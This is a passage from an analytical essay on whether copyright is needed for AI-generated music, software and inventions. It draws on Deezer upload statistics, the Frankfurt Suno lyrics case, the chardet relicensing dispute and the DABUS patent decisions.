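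Deezer first counted about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day, a tenth of all new music on the service, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). The daily average reached 90,000 in June 2026, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that these tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. The table also includes a figure that WIPO cites for April 2025 and others that Deezer announced between these two counts.

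| Month | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | roughly 90,000 |

Dividing the number of AI-generated tracks by their share of uploads gives the total number of uploads. Subtracting the AI-generated tracks from that total gives the number of other tracks, shown in the last column. That number has hardly changed, so the AI-generated tracks added to the other music and did not replace it.

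In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still gave the number as nearly 90,000. Either growth has levelled off since the summer or Deezer reused its earlier figure.

Deezer sells access to its detection software, so it has a commercial reason to make the problem look large. But it reports that the software wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000, or at most about nine a day, which is far too few to explain the trend.

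AI-generated tracks make up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. They accounted for about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in November 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and for between 1% and 3% in 2026. Most of the tracks are never played. Deezer judged up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. If that rate held in 2026, 15 to 45 of every 10,000 streams on the service would come from people listening to AI-generated music.

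The share is low partly because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Listeners on other services seem to come across them more often. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from competitors in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track in a large collection is not much, but 74% of streaming users in a separate eight-country survey thought they had none.

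### Why people upload tracks without copyright

A streaming service normally puts part of its revenue into a pool and divides it according to how often people play each track, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Suppose a service has €1 million to pay out for recordings in a month and counts 250 million streams. Each stream then earns 0.4 cents. These figures and the costs below are invented.

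Someone who generates 1,000 songs at 5 cents each and pays a distributor €25 a year for unlimited uploads has spent €75. He breaks even after 18,750 streams, or about 19 per song. A band that spends €2,000 on recording a single song needs 500,000 streams to break even.

Copyright adds little to the first uploader's income. In the illustration example, the copier ruined the seller by offering the same file for almost nothing. A copier on a streaming service can't undercut the original this way, because subscribers pay a monthly fee and nothing extra per track. He can only divert some of the plays to his own upload, and hardly anyone would bother to do that with a song that has 19 plays.

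Songwriters receive a separate, smaller payment, for which copyright does matter. In Germany, much of this money goes through GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. In *KI-Nutzungen am Beispiel von Audio*, GEMA's general counsel, Welp (2026), cited the Munich logo case when discussing song registration. He thought general prompts were probably not enough for copyright, though prompting did not automatically rule it out. An uploader who is honest about using AI may therefore not receive the songwriter's share of the revenue.

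A dishonest uploader can use bots to stream his own songs and collect the royalties. In 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a North Carolina musician with streaming fraud. According to the indictment, he had calculated that 1,040 automated accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that is about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. The services would soon have noticed that many streams of one song, but spread over 100,000 songs, they come to fewer than seven plays per song each day. The indictment alleges that he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs for this purpose. Such a scheme does not depend on copyright, because nobody copies songs that only bots play.

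Because the pool is finite, this money comes from other musicians. The American law firm Venable (2026) sees the central danger more in how AI music changes incentives than in its abundance. But fraud does not depend on AI. According to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, 8% of all streams on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI-generated tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for only 2.6 of the 8 percentage points. Most fraudulent streams on Deezer therefore went to other music.

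The services have begun to make bulk uploading less profitable. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it judges fraudulent, and in July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI-generated tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months, so the uploader with 19 plays per song would earn nothing there.

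Tidal, a smaller competitor, stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music on 15 July 2026 but still lets people listen to it. According to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*, the rule applies only if AI made every component of a track, so an uploader might avoid it by adding a few bars of real guitar. For most uploaders this rule is worse than a lack of copyright, because it takes away their royalties. If uploads to Tidal fell sharply while those to other services held steady, that would be good evidence that people upload for the royalties. Tidal had no figures to share when it announced the change.

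### Plentiful songs and costly productions

The Deezer figures are strong evidence that the quantity of AI-generated music does not depend on copyright. Supply grew ninefold in about a year and a half under a rule that denies such music copyright protection. Some uploaders may have believed they owned their songs, or planned to pass them off as their own compositions, but the law is unlikely to have made either group grow that fast.

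The figures are much weaker evidence about music that people want to hear. Deezer says these tracks are uploaded mainly for fraud, and supporters of the incentive argument never claimed that fraudsters need copyright. They would also expect a shortage of expensive recordings, not of songs that cost 5 cents to make.

Suppose a company spends €50,000 on an artificial singer, mostly on choosing songs, making videos and advertising. At 0.4 cents a stream, it needs 12.5 million streams to recover its money. A rival that uploads the same recordings under a similar name benefits from the advertising without paying for it. The company might also want to license a song to a film studio or a carmaker, but neither would pay much for a song that its competitors could use for free.

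Two AI-generated bands, The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust, have had millions of listens on Spotify. They are counterexamples to the claim that nobody would build an AI act without secure copyright. But the charts don't include projects that companies abandoned because of the legal risk.

Quality is just as hard to judge from the number of uploads. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of respondents could not tell two AI-generated songs from a real one. This suggests that a generated song can pass for a professional recording, at least briefly, but not that people would choose to hear it again.

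### The record producer's right

The uploader of a generated song may still have an exclusive right, because the record producer's right does not depend on an original work.

The EU directives do not define a recording, but a 1996 WIPO treaty that the EU has joined does. Its definition covers the fixation of a performance, of other sounds, or of "a representation of sounds". Fixation means storing the sounds so that a device can play them back. "Other sounds" include birdsong and traffic, so the right in a recording does not require a performer. A "representation of sounds" can be digital data that nobody has yet heard, such as a piece that a composer builds and saves on a computer without using a microphone.

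A generated track seems to qualify under this wording, because Suno's system produces data that represent sounds and stores them in a file. COMMUNIA also reads the law this way, and the 2020 study for the European Commission concluded that related rights could extend to audio productions without an author.

Others deny that there is any recording to protect. The composer Matthias Hornschuh (2023) said in a presentation, *Urheberrecht & Generative Künstliche Intelligenz*, that automatically generated output involves neither a recording nor the kind of achievement that related rights reward. He gave no reasons on the slide, but a possible reason is that a producer normally captures something, such as a singer in a studio, while a generator creates the file without capturing anything. This argument is too broad, because it would also exclude a dance track that a musician programmed entirely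 on a computer.

The purpose of the right provides a better argument against protection. In Pelham, a 2019 case about a sample from a recording by the band Kraftwerk, the Court of Justice explained that the right protects the producer's investment. Someone who types one line into Suno has invested almost nothing. The Court has already used similar reasoning to limit the database right, and it could do the same for recordings.

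The uploader could argue that legislators required a substantial investment in the database directive and could have set a minimum for recordings too, but did not. Someone who films a street musician on her phone has also spent nothing, and courts protect the sound without requiring proof of investment. The Court of Justice has not decided the question. Protection seems more likely under the present wording, which is presumably why Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier want legislators to exclude purely AI-generated content expressly.

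#### Who the producer would be

Under the treaty, the producer is the person or company that takes the initiative and has the responsibility for the first fixation. When a user requests a song from Suno, the user takes the initiative, but Suno's computers do the work. Similarly, a singer who rents a recording studio and pays for the session can be the producer of her own record, and the studio's owner does not become the producer by supplying the microphones. By this reasoning, the user has a better claim than Suno to be the song's producer.

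If a company runs a system to produce endless background music for shops and nobody asks for a particular track, the company itself would be the producer, because it decides that the music should exist. The contract between a company that offers a music generator and its users may also transfer any right from one to the other.

#### What the right would stop

If a user generates a sea shanty and a rival uploads the same file under another title, the user could stop him. The user could probably also stop a hip-hop producer from using two seconds of it, because the Court held in Pelham that even a very short sample can infringe if listeners would recognise it. But the right would not cover the tune, so the rival could still record it with his own band or ask Suno for a similar shanty. The right would also be no defence if the generator had reproduced somebody else's song. The law firm CMS reports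 that in July 2026 a Munich court largely ruled for GEMA on this kind of copying by Suno, though the judgment is not yet final.

If the user releases the shanty in 2026, the right lasts for 70 years from publication, until the end of 2096. That is 20 years longer than British protection for a computer-generated work and 45 years longer than the Ukrainian right. Although the EU has refused to create a special right for AI output, its existing law may protect generated music for longer than the countries that created one.

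Whether AI-generated tracks qualify as recordings may also affect payments for background music. Under EU law, record producers and performers share a payment when radio stations and public venues play commercially released recordings. If AI-generated tracks qualify, venues that refuse to pay because they play only those tracks may owe money, unless the rightholders have agreed to let them play the music without charge.

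Many people who uploaded to Deezer may have had a 70-year producer's right in their files, which complicates the test at the start of this section. The right probably did not motivate them, since bulk uploaders have little to fear from copiers. But the figures come from a market where protection is uncertain rather than absent, so they can't show what would happen if legislators removed the right. A strict reading of Parliament's request for public domain status would require them to remove it.

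### Human lyrics over generated music

A songwriter can also get protection by writing part of the song herself. On 17 December 2025, the Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled on a song with human lyrics and music from Suno (case 2-06 O 401/25).

The songwriter wrote the lyrics in April 2025 and gave them to a producer, who used Suno to turn them into a song. She made minor changes to the words in the process, and Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics* adds that Suno probably made some too. The producer released the song on a streaming platform. Another artist asked for the rights to the lyrics and was refused. According to The Decoder's *German court says "It's AI" isn't enough to void copyright*, she used large parts of them anyway, admitted on Twitch that the song did not belong to her, and urged her Instagram followers to listen before somebody banned it.

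The songwriter sought an injunction against the company that distributed the two new versions. The company replied that an AI system had written the lyrics and that nobody owned them. It submitted an expert opinion citing breaks in the story, formulaic sentences and a lack of poetic quality.

The court required the songwriter to respond to the opinion, because once a defendant offers concrete signs of AI use, the claimant has to explain how she created the text and which elements are her own. The songwriter swore in an affidavit that she had written the lyrics without AI, and the court believed her. According to Hogan Lovells, the court regarded the inconsistencies as strong indications of AI but also as possible expressions of artistic freedom. The court added that if she had used AI to create the lyrics, there would have been a strong case for denying them copyright.

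This was the right way to treat the expert opinion. People wrote clumsy lyrics long before chatbots existed, and treating bad writing as proof of AI would penalise the least skilled human writers. The finding is less secure than one made after a full trial, though, because the court decided in preliminary proceedings, where an affidavit can be enough. Deezer's software would not have helped either side, because it analyses sound, not who wrote the lyrics, and nobody disputed that the music came from Suno.

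The court treated Suno's altered version of the lyrics as an adaptation, which the songwriter's copyright still covered as long as the protected elements of her lyrics remained recognisable. It prohibited distribution of the entire song, although she owned only the words. *AI and Copyright – Judicial Landscape in Germany* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reported in June that an appeal was pending.

A person who spends an afternoon writing her own lyrics can therefore get considerable control over a song with generated music. That control covers only uses of her words, so if the other artist had taken only Suno's melody and written new lyrics, the songwriter would have had no claim based on her text. If the other artist had copied the recording itself, the producer might have objected under his related right.

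### Musicians' output and income

Musicians have not uploaded noticeably less since AI music generators arrived, at least on Deezer. The number of other tracks uploaded stayed between about 90,000 and 97,000 a day while AI-generated uploads multiplied. But that number includes AI-assisted tracks, and it could have stayed steady even if hobbyists had replaced professional musicians who gave up. It also doesn't measure musicians' income.

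The direct loss from the royalty pool is small on Deezer. If 45 of every 10,000 streams are genuine plays of AI-generated music, those tracks take €4,500 of every €1 million in royalties. They might take much more on a service that recommends them. A study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies, forecasts that nearly 25% of creators' revenue across the music sector will be at risk by 2028. Deezer cites the study and took part in it.

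In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) measured losses among freelancers who sell pictures and text. They compared freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to generative AI on a large online platform, before and after the new systems appeared. After the release of image generators, freelancers in image-related work got 3.7% fewer jobs a month and earned 9.4% less. After the release of ChatGPT, those in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less, and a record of good work did not protect freelancers from these losses.

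In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied demand instead, using about 1.4 million job posts on a global freelancing platform from 2021 to 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to work that is harder to automate. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. The remaining jobs in the exposed fields were more complex and paid better.

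Both studies cover the first months of systems much weaker than today's, so the effects may well be larger now. Neither compares places with different copyright rules, so they can't show whether protecting AI output would have made the losses larger or smaller.

Composers of production music, the ready-made tracks used in adverts and corporate videos, are probably the musicians most like these freelancers. Klawonn (2023) interviewed music experts for *Künstliche Intelligenz, Musik und das Urheberrecht* before the current generators existed. They already expected this kind of commercial music to suffer most, because its buyers care more about low cost than about a tailor-made piece. An advertising agency can generate thirty seconds of cheerful piano music for a few cents.

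Musicians who release songs under their own names have another advantage because many listeners care who made the music. In the November 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, though 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let its users exclude such tracks from search results. Reliable labelling of AI-generated music may help these musicians more than the copyright rule, because the lack of copyright does not keep generated songs off streaming services.

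## AI-written software and the cheap rewriting of protected code

Successful software is a harder test of whether investment depends on copyright than most generated songs are, because it is worth copying and often expensive to develop. AI weakens a software firm's copyright in two ways. AI-written code may have no author, and a competitor can use AI to rewrite a program cheaply even if people wrote all of the original.

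### What the Software Directive protects

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, protects computer programs as literary works if they pass the usual test of originality. When an employee writes a program as part of her job, only her employer may exercise the economic rights in it, unless a contract provides otherwise. European software companies normally control their products through this rule, but it gives a company no rights over code that an AI system wrote after an employee typed "add a login page".

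The directive also protects preparatory design work if a program can result from it later, which may help engineers more than illustrators. An engineer who writes twenty pages defining a program's modules and how they exchange data has probably created protected material, and its owner can forbid others to translate or adapt it. If an AI system then writes code that follows the design closely, the owner could argue that anyone who copies the code also copies the design. This argument works only if the code contains the engineer's own expression, because copyright does not protect the ideas and principles behind a program.

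Most programs mix human and generated code. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) compares them to *Zarya of the Dawn*, reasoning that a developer who creatively selects and arranges the parts of a program can have copyright in its structure, but not in the functions an AI system wrote. Code that a person wrote and an AI tool corrected stays protected as long as the person's expression remains recognisable.

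A pirate who copies such a program whole therefore still infringes. A competitor who copies only a generated function does not, but he first has to find out which functions are generated. This is hard because customers usually receive only object code, the version that computers read. If an AI system designed and wrote the whole program, the firm can still sell it and forbid customers by contract to pass on copies, but it has no copyright claim against a stranger who gets one.

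Open licences depend on copyright too, because they are permissions with conditions. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, allow almost any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL and the milder LGPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms, so that improvements remain free for everyone. FSFE points out that nobody can impose licence terms on code that copyright doesn't protect. A permissive project then loses little more than the notice requirement, but a copyleft project loses its main condition, so a company could improve an AI-generated module and sell the result without sharing the changes.

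### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives a figure of at least 65% for Snap. The share was lower outside the big companies, at least until recently. Fortune (2026) cites a January study that attributed about 29% of American Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub to AI.

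These figures measure how much of the code AI wrote, not who made the creative choices. If an engineer designs the modules and Claude fills them in, nearly all the lines are AI-written, but the structure may still be her creative work. Anthropic and Google sell AI coding tools, which gives them a reason to advertise high percentages. Still, a firm that thought its business depended on copyright in its code would hesitate to announce that AI writes most of it, since a copier's lawyer could quote the announcement in court.

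### Functions were never protected

SAS Institute spent 35 years developing a statistical analysis system. Customers wrote scripts for it in a special language. A competitor, World Programming, saw demand for other software that could run those scripts. It bought copies of a learning edition, studied how the program behaved, and wrote its own system to return the same outputs for the same inputs.

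In *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that copyright in a program does not cover what the program does, or the programming language and file formats it uses. The Court reasoned that protecting these would let a firm monopolise ideas and hold back technical progress. The licence for the learning edition of SAS's software allowed only non-production use, but the Court held that licence terms cannot stop a lawful user from observing, studying and testing a program while running it as the licence permits.

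The Court left open whether the SAS language might be a work in its own right. It also warned that someone who obtains source code, the version that programmers write and read, and uses it to create similar elements may be copying part of the program. World Programming had no access to the source code. When the case returned to London, the High Court found infringement only in the user manuals, according to RPC's *High Court reaffirms no copyright protection for computer program functionality*.

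When legislators adopted the Software Directive in 1991, copying a program was cheap, but a competitor who didn't want to infringe had to spend nearly as much as the original developer to write its own version. That cost protected the program's functions, which copyright left anyone free to reproduce.

### How a clean room works

A firm that wants to replace a program without copying it can use a clean room, which keeps the people who study the original apart from those who write the new version.

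1. Analysts study the original and write a specification of what it does, including the inputs it accepts, the results it returns and the errors it reports.
2. A reviewer removes anything from the specification that reproduces the original's code.
3. Programmers who have never seen the original code write a new program from the specification.
4. Testers give both programs the same inputs. Where the results differ, the analysts improve the specification and the programmers revise their code.

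The law doesn't require this separation, but it is good evidence that nothing was copied. Programmers who have never seen a text can hardly have copied it, so any similarities probably come from the task itself. In the EU, the analysts should watch the program run rather than decompile it (turn its object code back into a readable form). The directive allows decompiling without permission only where it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others.

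An AI agent, a system that can run commands and correct its own work, can carry out most of these steps. It can try thousands of inputs on the original overnight, record the results as tests and revise its code until the tests pass. Researchers now measure this ability. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), agents must rebuild an unfamiliar application after using it only through its ordinary interface. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) gives agents a public specification and three worked examples, forbids them to install the existing implementations, and grades the results with hidden tests.

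AI agents don't always succeed in rewriting software. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries from design documents that a language model had recovered from the originals. The agent also received a description of each library's interface and some of its tests, but the new versions passed only about a third of the tests the agent had not seen. Few customers would switch to such a replacement, so a rival still needs someone to find and fix its faults.

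### How the first maker's lead shrinks

In an example with invented figures, a firm develops a booking program for dentists. It earns €50,000 a month until a rival releases a rewritten version and, for simplicity, nothing afterwards. Before AI, the firm would have spent €200,000 on interviews and discarded prototypes to find out what dentists need, and €400,000 on writing the code. AI cuts the cost of writing the code by 90% and shortens the rival's rewrite from 18 months to two.

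| | Nobody uses AI | Only the rival uses AI | Both use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First maker's cost | €600,000 | €600,000 | €240,000 |
| Time without a rival | 18 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Earnings in that time | €900,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Result | €300,000 profit | €500,000 loss | €140,000 loss |

Copyright makes no difference to any of these results, even if people wrote the whole program, because the rival copies only the program's functions, which copyright does not protect. AI helps the first maker too, but the first maker still has to pay for the interviews and discarded prototypes. The rival learns what came of them for free by using the finished program, just as the copier of pictures waits to see which one sells.

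With AI on both sides, the first maker needs nearly five months to recover its costs, so a short delay to the rival's release could let it break even. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, give a reason to expect some delay. They studied 718 firms and found that AI tools made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. When firms used agents, code review took longer and more changes needed revision. If review and revision keep the rival off the market for five months instead of two, the first maker earns €250,000, a profit of €10,000 after costs.

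### The chardet dispute

The Python library chardet works out which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's code in 2006 and released it under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and in 2021 Blanchard still thought he had no way to change the licence. In March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude, under the MIT licence. The rewrite took five days, and he estimates that it would have taken him months at best without AI. The new version is 41 times as fast as the old one.

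According to Corbet (2026) in *The relicensing of chardet*, Pilgrim objected that the LGPL requires modified versions to keep the licence. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite did not change this, because the maintainers knew the old code so well, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of avoiding copying and that the result is what counts. He had started with an empty repository and instructed Claude not to use LGPL code. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting, found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7, whereas most earlier versions were more than 80% similar to their predecessors. The design also changed, from dozens of detectors running in parallel to twelve stages that process the text in sequence.

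Blanchard's logs show that the process was not a true clean room. He directed Claude to three older files, which were nearly all his own work. After Claude had finished the new detection engine, its helper agents read the old program's main detector file in full, although he had not asked for this. The version history attributes 510 of that file's 567 lines to Blanchard.

Similarity scores can be misleading. Corbet notes that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, yet most people would regard it as derived from the original. The EU Software Directive supports his point in principle, since it gives the owner control over translations and adaptations. The new architecture is therefore better evidence for Blanchard than the 0.04% similarity score. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the new release to stay under the LGPL. As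 far as he knew, he wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), nobody had identified any protected expression that survived from the earlier versions.

The new licence has so far stayed in place without a court ruling. In March, Corbet expected that it would, unless Pilgrim hired lawyers. Blanchard has since replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which is equivalent to putting the code in the public domain. He thereby avoided the question of whether copyright protects AI-generated code.

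That was prudent. Blanchard was closely involved in the design and reviewed the results, but his first list of requirements included "Clean, modern design" and "Benchmark often", about as open-ended as the prompts in the Munich logo case. The changelog of chardet credits the rewrite to "Dan Blanchard via Claude", which a copier could cite as evidence against his authorship. Perhaps nobody owns most of the new detection code, because none of Pilgrim's expression survives in it and Blanchard left too much of the writing to Claude.

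### Whether a model can forget the original

Claude's training data included chardet. When Blanchard asked it to recall the old program, it described much of the architecture but omitted several components and invented names for others. In a traditional clean room, a programmer with that much knowledge of the old program could not have worked on the new version.

World Programming won its case partly because it had never had the source code. Someone who rewrites chardet with a model trained on it can't use the same defence, but that doesn't make the rewrite an infringement. A novelist who has read a rival's book may still write one on the same subject, and to prove infringement the rival has to show that she took creative elements from it. By that standard, a model trained on the original can produce an independent version. To establish whether it did, someone has to compare the two programs,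 including their structure.

Critics of the chardet rewrite fear that people will strip a program's licence by having one AI session describe the program and a fresh one write the replacement. This imitates the two teams of a clean-room rewrite, but both sessions may use a model trained on the original source code. The description can also carry over the program's structure as well as its functions. When Sas and colleagues added recovered requirements and architecture documents to a plain statement of a library's purpose, the rebuilt version's division into modules became more similar to the original, rising from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original structure was creative, the new program might infringe even though the second session never opened the old files.

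The model was probably never trained on a closed program's source code, and the agent can observe only how the program behaves. A firm that sells a closed program therefore has less chance than an open-source project of winning in court against someone who rewrites its program. But open-source programs are easier to rewrite, because the projects publish their code and usually their tests.

### Secrecy, hosting, contracts and speed

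The Software Directive leaves other forms of protection intact, including trade secrets and contracts. A firm can keep its source code secret and deliver only object code. If an employee takes the source code to a competitor, trade-secret law can help the firm whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But secrecy does not stop a rival from using the program to work out its functions, as World Programming did.

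Many firms go further and run the program on their own computers. Customers use it through a browser and never receive a copy of the program. A rival can still study and imitate the screens, but would not get the records that dentists have already stored in the booking service. Moving those records may be enough trouble to keep many dentists from switching.

Hosting may also strengthen the firm's contracts. Under the directive, a contract cannot stop someone who has the right to use a copy of a program from studying how it works. A customer of a hosted service has no copy, so on a literal reading this rule does not cover him, and the provider may be free to ban him from using the service to develop a competing product. The Ryanair judgment similarly left the owners of unprotected databases free to restrict by contract how customers use them.

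A firm can also protect itself by improving its software faster than rivals can rewrite it. If the dental firm adds something useful every month, a rival who needs two months for each rewrite always sells an outdated version. AI makes this pace easier to sustain. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

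### What continued investment proves

Anthropic and Google have moved most of their programming to AI even though this weakens their copyright. This is good evidence against the claim that firms invest in software only if copyright protects the code. It is weaker evidence against the general incentive argument, because others cannot freely copy these firms' software. In Landes and Posner's terms, a password can keep the price above marginal cost just as an injunction can. The firms also still own copyright in their older code and in whatever structure their engineers design.

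Firms can protect AI-written code through secrecy, hosting and a head start, which is a serious problem for anyone proposing a new right in it. A supporter would have to identify software that firms would not develop even with these substitutes, and the largest firms provide no such example.

The substitutes have drawbacks for the public, though. Copyright lets a firm publish its source code and still object to copying, whereas secrecy works only if nobody else can read the code. Customers of a hosted program also lose it when the provider shuts down. Cheap rewriting can make up for some of this. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* tests whether agents can restore old scientific software that no longer installs and build new versions of industrial programs available only as closed products.

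### Projects that cannot hide their code

Some developers can't use these substitutes. A small firm that sells an offline tool for a single payment has to give customers a copy, and may earn too little to stay ahead with constant updates. Copyleft projects are worse off because they publish their source code and rely on copyright to keep improvements open. Their contributors often work without pay on the understanding that others will share in return, and a rewrite like chardet's can remove that condition in less than a week.

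Cheap rewriting can also deprive software companies of income. Some companies release a program under a copyleft licence and sell exceptions to businesses that want to keep their changes private. A manufacturer that pays €20,000 a year for such an exception has little reason to renew it once an AI rewrite costs €5,000.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software, notes that some projects refuse all AI-generated contributions. This policy avoids doubts about who owns the project's code, but it cannot stop an outsider from rewriting the program. Keeping the tests private would slow the outsider down but also make work harder for the project's volunteers.

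A well-known name is valuable even without copyright, but it did not help Pilgrim. Users download chardet more than 130 million times a month, and because Blanchard controlled the package, many of them received the new version with their next update. Corbet thinks the same code under a different name would have caused much less controversy.

Free-software developers could now also have AI agents rewrite proprietary programs as free ones. The GNU project, for which the GPL was written, began by reimplementing the proprietary operating system Unix. But if an AI system writes most of the new code, the developers may have no copyright with which to enforce a copyleft licence, and a company could take their version and distribute it as proprietary software.

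## Patents, the DABUS applications and the falling cost of invention

Copyright does not stop a rival from writing his own program with the same functions, but a patent can if the function is part of a patentable invention. Patent law requires more in return for this protection, but it is less strict about the use of AI. A firm may therefore get a patent on a machine-made invention even though it would get no copyright in a machine-made picture.

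### The patent bargain

Under the patent bargain, an inventor discloses her invention and in return may stop others from making, using or selling it for up to 20 years from the date she applies. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so engineers can learn from an invention long before its patent ends.

To be patented, an invention must be new, meaning that nobody anywhere had made it public before the inventor applied. It must involve an inventive step, so it can't have been obvious to the "skilled person", an imaginary specialist who knows what others have published in the field but is not especially inventive. It must also be useful in some kind of industry. Examiners compare the application with the prior art, which is everything that was public before the filing date.

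The public gains most from a patent when the inventor could have kept the invention secret, as a manufacturer often can with a production process. It gains less from the description of a new bottle, because anyone who buys the bottle can see its shape. A patent on the bottle is worth granting mainly if nobody would have designed the bottle without one.

AI may make disclosure riskier for the inventor. A competitor can give a published application to an AI system and ask for a product that does the same job but falls outside the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. Quinn (2026) warns in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the economic basis for discovering new medicines. Firms that fear such imitation may keep more of their processes secret. Drug companies can keep less secret because they have to tell regulators what their medicines contain.

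### A container and a beacon

In late 2018, Stephen Thaler, who later failed to get American copyright in a machine-made picture, applied for European and British patents on two inventions. One was a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with matching bulges and hollows on its inner and outer surfaces. The other was a light that attracts attention in an emergency. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both. Thaler said that he had trained DABUS only in general knowledge of the field, that he had not built it to solve either problem, and that the machine itself had recognised that its results were new. The British courts assumed this was true for the purposes of the case, without investigating it.

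The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents under the European Patent Convention, a treaty that is separate from EU law. Thaler first told the EPO that he had acquired the right to the container patent as DABUS's employer. Nine days later he said that he was its successor in title because he owned the machine. He also made the incentive argument that patents would encourage people to develop AI systems, and that without them, investment that led to AI-made inventions would go unprotected.

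*J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), a decision by the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal, rejected the application because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. As an alternative, Thaler had offered to name no inventor and claim the patent as the machine's owner and creator. The board agreed that the duty to name an inventor arguably does not apply when no human made the invention. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still have obtained the right to the patent from the inventor, and a machine has no rights to transfer.

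The board made two other remarks that matter more for future applicants. It thought AI-made inventions were arguably patentable, because how an invention came about seems to play no role in European patent law. It also knew of no case law that would stop a machine's user or owner from naming himself as the inventor. The EPO does not check whether the named person made the invention.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2023. Lord Kitchin, who had decided the pool-game case as a High Court judge, wrote the judgment. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* explains that the court held that the Patents Act gives nobody a right to patent an invention that a machine generated autonomously. Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated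 tool. The patent office's lawyer had told Kitchin during the hearing that the office would not have objected to a form naming Thaler as the inventor.

Two days after the judgment, Thaler filed such a form for a related application, but he attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously and that he was not an inventor by traditional criteria. In the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), a deputy judge found that these statements clearly identified DABUS, not Thaler, as having devised the invention, and Thaler lost again. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) notes that the court sympathised with him as a victim of his own honesty. It adds that other applicants are certainly naming people for inventions that AI made, and that nobody scrutinises them.

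### How Germany lets the application proceed

Thaler did better in Germany, where he offered the patent office four ways to address inventorship. The Federal Court of Justice accepted only the last in *DABUS* (2024).

| Thaler's proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Name DABUS as the inventor | Rejected |
| Name nobody | Rejected |
| Name Thaler, but add to the description that DABUS created the invention | Rejected |
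| Name Thaler, "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" | Accepted |

The third and fourth proposals describe the same events, but the sentence added to the third cast doubt on whether Thaler was the inventor. The fourth made clear that he was the inventor and had used DABUS to make the invention.

The court held that a person can be the inventor if her contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if the contribution is not inventive by itself. The judges listed contributions that might be enough, including owning the system, training it in a special way, starting the search and selecting from several results, but did not decide which of them are. In their view, no existing system looks for inventions without any human preparation or influence, so an applicant can always find somebody to name.

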